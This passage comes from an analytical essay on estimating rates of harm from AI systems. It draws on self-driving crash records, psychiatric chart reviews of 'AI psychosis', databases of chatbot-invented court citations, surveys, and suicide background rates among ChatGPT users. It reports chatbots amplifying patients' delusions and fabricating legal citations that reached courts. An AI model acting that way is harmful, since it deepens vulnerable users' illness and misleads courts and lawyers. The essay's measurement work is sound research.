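Self-driving cars are a rare case in which researchers can test how well news-based counts track actual events. Companies that test these cars on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly collisions in these records with monthly self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

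The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none. The news-based count therefore accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in collisions (0.123 squared). Late news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch. Allowing for a two-month delay raised the correlation to 0.199, the highest for any shift of up to six months, but even that wasn't statistically significant.

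The researchers also used each series to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion and Unmitigated", according to the level and trend of the risk. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

That is barely better than guessing. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision in every month. The study gives the comparison period as January 2019 to February 2025 and also as 85 months. Those dates cover 74 months, so either the dates or the count must be wrong.

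Even with unbiased news coverage, we shouldn't expect a correlation of 1, because the monthly counts are so small. Suppose California recorded an average of 8 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and each collision had the same 8% chance of reaching the database. The expected correlation would be only about 0.46. The actual correlation was 0.123, so the small counts probably don't explain all of the mismatch.

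The two sources also cover somewhat different events. The state's records include minor bumps that no newspaper would mention, and the database includes some incidents outside California. News coverage might therefore track serious crashes better than collisions in general. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals, but matching individual crashes between the two sources would show whether it does and give q directly for each level of severity.

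The mileage records also make it possible to calculate how the rate of incidents changed over time. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed almost flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The decline wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it may be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can extract more from the database than a statistical model can. By reading the entries, they identified Waymo's first incident in California, Cruise's arrival there, and Cruise's later withdrawal. These events reflect changes in how many cars were on the road, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't show whether each car had become more dangerous.

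A car crash is sudden and often public, and people can usually tell that a self-driving car was involved. Harm from a chatbot's advice is often gradual, private and hard to trace to the chatbot, so a count of news stories is unlikely to track it any better than it tracks self-driving car crashes.

### Which laws would help

California's rules for self-driving cars provide both a numerator and a denominator. The main AI laws do much less for harm from advice.

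| Law | What companies must do | More cases in public view? | A denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities | Few | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk to the EU AI Office | Only if someone publishes them | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitor high-risk systems after release | Not directly | Perhaps, but only inside the company |
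| California SB 53 | Report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Almost none | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Report similar events | Almost none | No |
| California SB 243 | Report crisis referrals by companion chatbots | No | Partly |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is more relevant here than Articles 72 and 73, because it applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. Articles 72 and 73 cover "high-risk systems," and a general-purpose chatbot isn't normally one under the Act. Article 72 requires companies to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform but doesn't specify a method. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. They also note that the authorities who receive the reports have no mandate to combine or publish them, so regulators could end up with a much better count than anyone else.

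SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only a handful of frontier developers. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives companies 15 days to report an incident. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Neither law is aimed at ordinary advice. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides in a year wouldn't meet the threshold.

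SB 243 comes closest to providing a denominator for mental health. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state every year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number would be hard to interpret by itself, because it would rise if a company's classifier became more sensitive, and one person could account for dozens of referrals. An analyst would also need to know how many people used the chatbot and how many of them received a referral.

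A law modeled on the car rules would make chatbot companies report every death or serious injury that someone had linked to their product, along with the number of users and conversations. That would supply a denominator and remove most of the losses late in the reporting chain. It wouldn't help with the early losses, because a company can't report a harm that nobody has connected to its chatbot. If the law made the last three steps in the first table certain, q would rise to 18% for the suicides but only to 0.75% for the late diagnoses.

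## Rates from hospital records, court records and surveys

Even without a reporting law, researchers can choose a group in advance, such as every patient of one hospital, and search everyone's records for signs of harm. They then know both the numerator and the denominator, and they can count patients who never contacted a journalist or support group. The search still misses any harm that nobody wrote down, so the reporting fraction matters here too.

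### Two searches of psychiatric records

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of the public psychiatric service in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 2022 and June 2025, the service saw 53,974 patients and its staff wrote 10.7 million notes. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and then agreed on 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmed their mental health. Of these 38, eleven had delusions, six were suicidal or had harmed themselves, and five had an eating disorder. The rest fell into smaller groups, such as patients with mania or compulsions.

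The definition of harm was broad and could include asking a chatbot about suicide methods or using one to count calories during an eating disorder. Some of these patients might have done the same with a search engine.

The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. We can't conclude from these notes that harm and benefit are about equally common, because staff have more reason to record that a chatbot reinforced a delusion than that it explained a diagnosis well, and people whom a chatbot helped enough to stay out of psychiatric care don't appear in the notes.

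In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched a group four times as large, the 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients who had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI in more than an incidental way. In 28 of them, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse, which the researchers call AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

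The raters agreed on 86.1% of these classifications. If they used the three categories in roughly the final proportions, chance would have produced about 35% agreement, so kappa would be about 0.79. That is much higher than the kappa of 0.52 for delusions in the Human Line Project's accounts, perhaps because clinicians had already examined these patients.

The researchers then sorted the 28 cases by the role the chatbot had played:

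| Role | What it means | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in someone who was healthy | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 people with AI-themed delusions. A first episode of psychosis can come after years of other mental illness. In the first group, 25 patients had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had already been in a psychiatric hospital, so the high share of first episodes doesn't show that chatbots were making healthy people psychotic.

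Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in early psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Note-taking could also explain part of the difference, since psychiatrists ask new patients a wide range of questions but may never bring up chatbots with someone whose schizophrenia they have treated for ten years.

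### Why the two rates differ fivefold

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| What counted as a case | Any potentially harmful effect on mental health | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis |
| Cases | 38 | 28 |
| Cases per 100,000 patients | 70 | 13 |
| 95% range, chance only | 50–97 | 9–19 |

The ranges in the last row come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 5.3 for 28 cases. This gives a rough 95% range of 28 ± 1.96 × 5.3, or 18 to 38 cases. The exact method gives 18.6 to 40.5, because the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. Dividing the exact limits by 215,712 patients gives 9 to 19 cases per 100,000. The Danish and American ranges are far apart, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference between the two rates.

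Most of the difference comes from the case definition. Only 11 of the 38 Danish patients were in the delusions group, which gives a rate of 20 per 100,000. Fewer than five other patients had mania or a related state. If four of them were also psychotic, the Danish rate would be 28 per 100,000. With only 11 cases, chance could easily produce the difference between 20 and 13 per 100,000.

Vanderbilt's figure would rise to 26 per 100,000 if it included the 28 patients with AI-themed delusions but no documented chatbot use. Some of these patients may have used chatbots without anyone recording it. The ranking of the two hospitals could therefore depend on how researchers classify a patient who believes an AI is controlling him but has no recorded chatbot use.

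The search terms make the gap harder to explain. The Danish search would miss a note that mentioned only "AI" or the name of another company's chatbot. The Vanderbilt team did search for "AI", according to the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, and "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for only 15 of its 28 cases. A Danish search with Vanderbilt's terms would probably have found more cases and widened the gap. The mix of patients may also contribute to the gap, if the Danish service treats fewer people with mild illness.

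Both searches also depend on what staff choose to write. Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had any note that mentioned a chatbot, whereas Diel and colleagues cite surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health. If a quarter of the Danish patients did so, staff mentioned chatbots in the notes of fewer than 1 in 100 of them. If staff recorded harmful use just as rarely, the 38 cases would represent about 4,000. That estimate is surely too high, because fewer people used chatbots in the study's early years and because clinicians are more likely to mention a chatbot that features in a patient's delusions, though nobody knows how much more likely.

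In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" and says that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase in such notes. Both could well be true. But the count could also overstate the harm chatbots caused in these cases, which are labelled only "potentially harmful", because some of the 38 patients would have been just as ill without a chatbot.

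The choice of hospital can bias a rate too. Psychiatric News reports that Vanderbilt's clinicians began their study after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, and hospitals that noticed no increase are less likely to do such a study. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of these patients after reading the news, but it didn't come, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). His experience is consistent with Vanderbilt's rate, at which a psychiatrist who saw 1,000 patients over the same period would expect 0.13 cases and have an 88% chance of seeing none.

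### Why neither figure is a rate per chatbot user

The denominator in both studies is psychiatric patients, which includes people who never used a chatbot and leaves out the far larger number of chatbot users who were not patients. Dividing the 38 Danish cases by the region's 1.4 million inhabitants gives 2.7 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 70 per 100,000 patients. If half the inhabitants used chatbots, the rate would be 5.4 per 100,000 users over nearly three years, assuming that everyone harmed was treated in the regional service and that staff recorded the harm.

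Bergson and colleagues describe their 0.013% as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but only the numerator has that restriction. The denominator of 215,712 patients also includes people who came for other conditions. If 5% of all these patients had a psychotic disorder, the share of psychotic patients with AI psychosis would be 0.26%, or twenty times the published figure.

The Vanderbilt study also says that its estimate "converges" with OpenAI's figures for possible psychosis or mania. It's hard to see why these numbers should agree, because OpenAI measured signs of illness in a single week and the study measured apparent harm over more than three years.

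### Invented citations in court

Court cases invented by chatbots are one kind of bad AI advice that other people have a reason to look for. When someone cites an invented case, the opposing lawyer and the judge can look it up.

The background rate is also close to zero. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, mention a made-up citation from 2009 but describe such fabrications as rare before language models, so almost every citation of a nonexistent case points to AI. However, their automated checker also found more than ten typos that lawyers had made in citations before ChatGPT existed, so a count of smaller errors, such as wrong page numbers, would have to subtract a background rate.

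Most people take the numerator from a database that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, though he makes exceptions for some unconfirmed allegations. The harm varies a lot. Many people got only a warning, while one lawyer in Colorado had to pay a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs.

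Two commercial research services, Lexis and Westlaw, also label decisions that discuss suspect citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June 2026 Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, Lexis 889 and Westlaw 797. All three counts depend on a judge writing about the problem, so they may be incomplete even though they are fairly close. About 720 of Charlotin's cases came from federal courts and 340 from state courts, although state courts handle the great majority of American lawsuits. State trial court decisions are harder to find, so many cases from those courts are probably missing.

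A looser definition makes the numerator harder to interpret. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts confirmed, suspected and disputed cases together, and Lee warns that the 100 entries aren't necessarily 100 different judgments. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%. Lee points out that these shares don't show which group makes mistakes more often. That would require knowing how many filings each group wrote with AI.

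### Filings or lawyers as the denominator

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that signs of AI drafting rose from almost none of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. This estimate depends heavily on the method. With different settings, a single detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints. To calibrate their estimate, the researchers compared new complaints with filings from Charlotin's database and with filings from before ChatGPT.

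Suppose a court receives 10,000 filings and 20 of them contain invented cases. If people used AI to write 10% of the filings, the rate is 2% of AI-assisted filings. The rate falls to 0.6% if they used AI for a third of the filings, and to 0.2% if they used it for 98%. Complaints are also not ideal to sample, because they mostly set out facts, and invented cases tend to appear in briefs and motions, where people argue about the law.

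Counting lawyers is simpler. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry survey which found that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI at work. If 60% of the roughly 1.3 million lawyers in the United States use such tools, that makes 780,000. Lawyers were responsible for about 40% of the 1,058 American cases, or roughly 420. On that assumption, about 1 in 1,800 lawyers who use AI had been caught in three years. This rate is a little too high if some lawyers were caught twice. People who represent themselves account for the other 60% of cases, but there is no similar denominator for them.

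### How many invented citations nobody catches

Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered." The UNC Law Library article is less reassuring. It notes that the databases contain only instances in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how many there could be. They asked eight versions of ChatGPT to draft the same 92 legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations, or about 11 per document. The share that was invented or had the wrong case name fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. If errors are independent, the chance that a document with 11 citations contains at least one is:

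1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹¹ ≈ 53%

At 1.23%, the chance would be 13%. Charlotin logged 1,273 cases worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026. If 53% of unchecked drafts contained a bad citation and courts caught every one, those cases would have come from only about 2,400 unchecked drafts. That seems far too few if AI-assisted filings are as common as the Stanford research suggests. Either most people check their citations, or their tools are much more accurate than GPT-5.1 was in this experiment, or courts miss most of the errors. All three may be partly true. Charlotin attributes a decline in new cases during 2026 largely to better AI.

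An audit could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would draw, say, 2,000 briefs at random and look up every case they cite. If 10 briefs contained an invented case and judges had noticed two of the 10, the reporting fraction would be about 20%, though with a wide margin of error.

Software could help find errors in briefs. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the best error-finding agent, built on GPT-5, found 84% of the errors they had planted in excerpts from real briefs. However, only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong, even though half of the excerpts contained planted errors. In ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer, an even smaller share of its flags would be right. A person would still have to check each flagged passage, but this takes minutes, whereas nobody can look up whether a chatbot delayed someone's cancer diagnosis.

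### Asking people directly

Surveys reach people who never see a psychiatrist or a judge, but when a harm is rare, false positives can outnumber real cases, as they can with a classifier. Suppose AI advice has made 1 in 10,000 adults psychotic, and a survey asks 10,000 adults whether this has happened to them. One person should truthfully answer yes. If 1% of respondents click through without reading and half of those choose "yes", there will be 50 false cases for every real one. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the ratio of false to real cases stays the same.

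Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, asked about something more common. In July 2025 they surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They removed 7 people who skipped too many questions and 44 who failed at least one of two attention checks. Of the 952 who remained, 846 had used generative AI.

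On a screening questionnaire, 241 of these users scored at elevated risk of psychosis. The table compares them with the 605 who scored at low risk. An elevated score is only a reason for a clinician to look further, and most people who get one will never develop a psychotic disorder.

| Answer | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22% | 10% |
| Regards AI as a therapist | 46% | 22% |
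| "AI communicates things to me that only I can understand" | 25% | 8% |
| "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me" | 17% | 3% |

Buck and Maheux report these differences as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds ratio for regarding AI as a therapist is 3.1, but people at elevated risk were only about twice as likely to do so (46% versus 22%).

Careless answers could account for some of the differences. If careless people had a 50% chance of passing each of the two attention checks, a quarter of them would pass both. Since 44 people failed, about 15 careless people would have stayed in the sample. People who answered the screening questionnaire at random would nearly always be placed in the elevated-risk group. If they also answered the AI questions at random, they would agree with each statement about 40% of the time, because two of the five possible answers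 count as agreement. About 6 of the 41 people at elevated risk who said AI gave them facts about others working to harm them would then be careless respondents. Removing all 15 would lower the 17% to about 15%, so most of the difference would remain.

The survey's wording is a bigger problem. One statement describes AI systems as an attempt by powerful people to control the world, and 15% of the low-risk group agreed. Many of them may have been expressing a political opinion. The survey also didn't establish that chatbots had harmed anyone, and people who are becoming unwell may use chatbots more because of their symptoms. It is better evidence about exposure, showing that young adults with symptoms that may precede psychosis are no more likely than others to have tried AI but use it more heavily.

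### When a survey finds no cases

A survey that finds nobody with a rare harm still sets an upper limit on how common it is. If a share p of the population has been harmed, the chance that a random sample of n people includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,000 people answer honestly and none has been harmed, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3 million people among a billion users. Ruling out a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people would take about 30,000 honest respondents with no cases among them. The rule also applies to patient records: Vanderbilt's raters found no coauthor cases among 28 patients, but such cases could still make up as much as 11% of AI psychosis cases at similar hospitals.

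### Asking about friends and relatives

Researchers can cover more people by asking each respondent about everyone they know. They have used this method, called network scale-up, to estimate the size of groups that ordinary surveys miss. They divide the number of cases respondents report by the total number of people the respondents know.

For *In Search of AI Psychosis* (2025), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers whether AI psychosis had affected them or anyone close to them, including relatives, coworkers and their 100 closest friends. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. If each respondent's circle contained 150 people, that is 77 cases among 623,400 people, or about 1 in 8,000. Alexander concluded that AI psychosis affects about 1 in 10,000 people a year under a loose definition and 1 in 100,000 under a strict one.

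The method reduces the effect of false answers. If 1% of respondents invented a case, a survey that asked respondents about themselves would find a prevalence of at least 1%. Here they would add about 42 cases, or 1 in 15,000 people, though that would still be more than half of the 77 cases.

Alexander's readers are not a random sample either. Many follow AI closely and probably know unusually heavy users. People with a story to tell were also more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely, the estimate is about twice as high as it should be. The figure of 150 is a guess, and the result changes in proportion to it. Treating the total as a yearly rate also assumes nearly all the cases began within about a year.

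Other errors make the estimate too low. Many people with a delusion hide it from their coworkers, and someone who is becoming psychotic may have lost touch with the friends who would have reported it. If two readers know the same person, the survey counts that person twice among the cases and twice among the 623,400. This overlap doesn't bias the rate, but it makes the survey less precise than its size suggests.

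For a rough comparison, the Danish records show 11 patients with delusions among 1.4 million inhabitants over nearly three years, or about 0.3 per 100,000 a year. Alexander's strict estimate is about three times as high, and his loose one about 35 times as high. Psychiatric notes leave out people who never sought treatment or whose doctors never asked about chatbots. Blog readers may also describe a friend as psychotic when a psychiatrist would only call the friend eccentric.

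## How much harm to expect by coincidence

Some of the people counted as cases in hospital studies and surveys would have fallen ill without using a chatbot. An analyst can estimate how many from the background rate of the illness and compare that with the number of cases found. Vaccine monitors use the same method to check whether more people fall ill after a shot than coincidence would explain.

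The expected number of cases, E, is the number of people exposed (N) multiplied by the background rate per year (b) and the length of the risk window in years (w):

E = N × b × w

The risk window is the time window from the case definition. The background rate should come from people of the same age, sex and country. Suppose a million people try a new app, an illness strikes 6 in every 100,000 people a year, and the window is one month. We would then expect 5 cases by coincidence. If doctors find 12, the observed-to-expected ratio is 12 ÷ 5, or 2.4. With so few cases, the 95% range for the ratio is wide, from about 1.2 to 4.2.

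### Suicide and psychosis among ChatGPT users

*Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Suicide Collaborators, 2025) estimates that 746,000 people died by suicide in 2021, a rate of 9.0 per 100,000. The World Health Organization's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* gives a slightly lower total of 727,000. A meta-analysis in *The Lancet Public Health* found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% range of 22.0 to 31.7.

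The table applies these rates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025 and to the 1.2 billion reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). It assumes that the number of users stays the same all year and that ChatGPT has no effect on anyone.

| Expected by coincidence | 800 million users | 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides per year | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| Suicides per week | 1,400 | 2,100 |
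| First episodes of psychosis per year | 213,000 | 319,000 |
| First episodes of psychosis per week | 4,100 | 6,100 |

The larger user total may count some people twice, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. If a tenth of the 1.2 billion are duplicates, the figures in the last column are about 11% too high.

Many people who die by suicide will therefore have recent chats on their phones, whatever ChatGPT told them. If half of the 1.2 billion had used it in the previous 24 hours, about 150 people a day would die by suicide within 24 hours of using it. These numbers can't show that a chat caused or prevented any death. They also can't show that ChatGPT is harmless, because the calculation assumes it has no effect.

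OpenAI's figure of 560,000 users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania is 137 times the 4,100 first episodes in the table, but the first figure is a prevalence and the second an incidence. If about 1 person in 250 has a psychotic disorder at any time, 800 million users would include 3.2 million of them, and the ratio would fall from 137 to 0.18. The lower ratio can't be used to estimate ChatGPT's effect either, because it compares people who showed possible signs in one week's messages with people who have a diagnosis.

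### Altman's 1,500 deaths a week

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did a similar calculation in a September 2025 interview (transcribed in The Singju Post's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Interview on Tucker Carlson Show*). He said that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT. "Assuming this is right", about 1,500 of the people who die by suicide each week would have been talking to ChatGPT.

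Altman's estimate is fairly accurate. WHO's 727,000 deaths a year come to about 14,000 a week, so his starting figure was 7% too high. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users that July and 800 million in October, or roughly 9% to 10% of the world's population. Together these figures give 1,200 to 1,400 deaths a week.

Altman then said that these people "probably talked about it" with ChatGPT, which doesn't follow. Fortune (2025) set the remark beside WHO's yearly total, which supports the 15,000 figure but doesn't show what anyone discussed.

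OpenAI's estimate from the following month allows a rough check. It implies that 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For half of the 1,400 weekly deaths to come from this group, its members would have to die by suicide at a rate of about 3% a year, more than 300 times the world average. Altman could still be right, since some people may have talked about suicide in an earlier week or in words that the classifier missed. Finding out would require matching death records to conversations.

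### Matching the background rate to the users

The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000, but ChatGPT's users are not a cross-section of the world. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Very few of them die by suicide, and few of them should be using ChatGPT. Leaving them out raises the rate to about 12 per 100,000, which increases the expected deaths among 800 million users from 72,000 to 96,000.

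The adults who use ChatGPT are also younger than adults in general. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of OpenAI's usage study, describes them as increasingly likely to be young and female. The mean age at death by suicide is about 47, and in most countries young adults have lower suicide rates than old people. Matching on age within the adult population would therefore lower the expected number of suicides again. It would raise the expected number of psychotic episodes, because psychosis usually begins in early adulthood.

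Users' sex makes less difference to the expected number of deaths. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives suicide rates of 12.3 per 100,000 for men and 5.6 for women. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with typically female names now account for most usage. If women are 55% of users, the rate matched to this mix is 8.6 per 100,000, only 4% lower than with an even split.

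As the share of women among users grows, the expected number of suicide deaths falls but the expected number of attempts rises. In the GBD study, men account for 70% of the deaths, but women account for 60% of the attempts that were fatal or needed medical care. There were about 7 such attempts for every death, which implies about 530,000 a year among 800 million users. WHO suggests there may be more than 20 other attempts for every adult who dies, which would imply over 1.4 million a year.

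Users' country matters most when the analyst is studying only one country. The world suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 in 2021 and Africa's was 11.5, according to UN News (2025), while the GBD study puts eastern Europe's at 19.2. The GBD study also estimates 55,500 suicides in high-income North America (mostly the United States and Canada). The region has about 370 million inhabitants, so its rate is 15 per 100,000. An analyst who applied the world rate to 100 million American users would expect 9,000 suicides a year instead of 15,000 and might attribute the other 6,000 to chatbots.

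### People who talk to a chatbot about suicide

Matching on risk is more important than any of these adjustments. People who tell a chatbot that they are planning suicide are much more likely to die by suicide than the average user, but there seems to be no published estimate of how much more. The table shows how many of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate would die within various periods after the conversation if ChatGPT made no difference. The three background rates are the world average and two invented multiples of it.

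| Background rate per 100,000 a year | Within a day | Within a week | Within 30 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (average) | 0.3 | 2 | 9 | 108 |
| 90 (10 times average) | 3 | 21 | 89 | 1,080 |
| 900 (100 times average) | 30 | 207 | 888 | 10,800 |

Suppose researchers found that 50 of these people had died within a week. That would be 24 times the expected number at the average rate, but about a quarter of the expected number at the highest rate. It would look as if ChatGPT were killing people in the first case and saving them in the second.

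A short window leaves out most coincidental deaths, along with any slow harm. But the table assumes that each person's risk is the same all year, which is unlikely, because people probably bring up suicide when their risk is highest. Deaths would then cluster in the days after the conversation even if ChatGPT had no effect, so the cluster by itself wouldn't be evidence that ChatGPT caused them.

### Why the method suits bromide better than suicide

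Analysts rarely have a complete count of cases to compare with the expected number. If they use reports instead, the ratio also depends on the reporting fraction, q. Dividing the earlier identity, R = T × (b + x) × q, by the expected number, T × b, gives:

reports ÷ expected cases = q × (1 + x ÷ b)

The ratio can be well above 1 even when most cases go unreported, if the excess rate x is many times the background rate b. When x is a small fraction of b, the ratio will be close to q, and we can learn almost nothing about the advice from it.

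The next table compares two harms over a billion person-years of chatbot use. For each harm, AI advice adds 100 cases and people report 5% of all cases. The poisoning figures are invented.

| | Unusual poisoning | Suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without AI advice | 1 | 90,000 |
| Actual cases | 101 | 90,100 |
| Reports | 5 | 4,505 |
| Reports ÷ expected cases | 5 | 0.05 |
| Ratio if people reported every case | 101 | 1.001 |

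Five reports of the poisoning are enough to cause concern. If coincidence produces an average of one case a year, there will be five or more reports in only about 1 year in 270, even if every case is reported. The bromide case also stands out because coincidence would rarely produce it.

For suicide, even perfect reporting wouldn't reveal the excess. The number of deaths would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 300, three times the excess. Error in the background rate is a bigger problem. WHO's and GBD's totals for the same year differ by 2.6%, equivalent to about 2,300 of the 90,000 expected deaths, or 23 times the excess.

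Financial losses are more common and harder to count. If 5% of users would lose money on a bad investment in any given year, a billion users would include 50 million of them, and no register records such losses the way death registers record deaths. A narrower definition can sometimes help. Very few people would send money to a fund made up by a chatbot if they had never talked to one, so the background rate for that harm is close to zero, as it is for invented court cases. But the narrow definition leaves out ordinary bad advice, such as putting all one's savings into a single real company, which probably costs people more.

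### How large an excess would show in national figures

If chatbots caused enough suicides, national totals would rise. The global figures can't show a rise yet, because WHO's latest estimates are for 2021 and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Euronews' *World Suicide Prevention Day* (September 2026) still cited WHO's estimate of more than 720,000 deaths a year.

The 55,500 suicides in high-income North America are a reasonable stand-in for a large country's total. If chance were the only source of variation, the standard deviation would be √55,500, or about 236, and an excess of 1.96 standard deviations, about 460 deaths, would stand out from a correctly predicted total. But suicide also rises and falls with the economy, access to guns and many other things. If these add a further variation with a standard deviation of 3% of the total, the two combine like this:

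standard deviation = √(55,500 + (0.03 × 55,500)²) ≈ 1,680 deaths

The smallest excess that would stand out is then about 3,300 deaths.

| Variation from causes other than chance | Smallest excess that would stand out | Share of all suicides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1,200 | 2.1% |
| 3% | 3,300 | 5.9% |
| 5% | 5,500 | 9.8% |

With 200 million chatbot users in the region and a background rate of 15 per 100,000, about 30,000 users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Chatbots could raise every user's risk by 10%, causing another 3,000 deaths a year, and the total would still look normal if it usually varies by 3%. Those 3,000 deaths would be about 90 times the 33 cases in the California proceeding against OpenAI, not all of which involve a death. Chatbots could also prevent 3,000 suicides a year without a noticeable change in the total.

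Even a clear excess could have other explanations, including a change in how officials classify deaths. WHO warns that officials often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. The GBD researchers tried to correct for this by adding 75,149 deaths, mostly from the undetermined category, to the 303,541 coded as suicides in the 2015 records they used, an increase of 25%. If coroners now find chat logs that make a person's intentions clear, they may classify some deaths as suicides that they would once have left undetermined. That would raise the official total even if the true number of suicides had not changed.

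A harm concentrated in a smaller group is easier to see when that group is examined separately. In 2021, 18,157 people aged 10 to 24 died by suicide in the Americas, according to PAHO's *Suicide among adolescents and young adults on the rise in the Americas* (2026). At 3% variation, an excess of about 1,100 deaths would be noticeable in this age group but not in the total for all ages.

However, the analyst also has to predict how the rate would have changed without chatbots. PAHO reports that the rate in this age group rose by 38% over the 21 years to 2021, or about 1.5% a year. If that trend continued, the rate in 2026 would be about 8% higher than in 2021. Anyone who used the 2021 rate as the background would then find an excess of more than 1,400 deaths, enough to stand out, even if chatbots had contributed to none of them. The worldwide rate for all ages has fallen, from 14.9 per 100,000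 in 1990 to 9.0 in 2021, so using the 2021 rate as the worldwide background could hide a real increase of about 8%.

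## Separating the AI's effect from the user's own risk

A background rate is useful only if it fits the people who asked for advice, and those people may already have been at unusual risk. Suppose a woman with chest pain asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor, it tells her to wait, and she has a heart attack the next day. The advice harmed her only if she would otherwise have done something safer. She may have asked because she was hoping for a reason to stay home, and without the chatbot she might have found the same reassurance through a search engine or from her sister, or gone to bed.

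Nobody can observe what one person would have done without the advice. Researchers can compare people who used a chatbot with people who didn't, but the two groups often differ in other ways.

### When trouble leads to chatbot use

People in trouble may be more likely to ask a chatbot for advice, so harm that follows the advice may not have been caused by it. Epidemiologists call this problem confounding by indication. For example, people who take antidepressants attempt suicide more often than people who don't, partly because depression is the reason, or indication, for the prescription.

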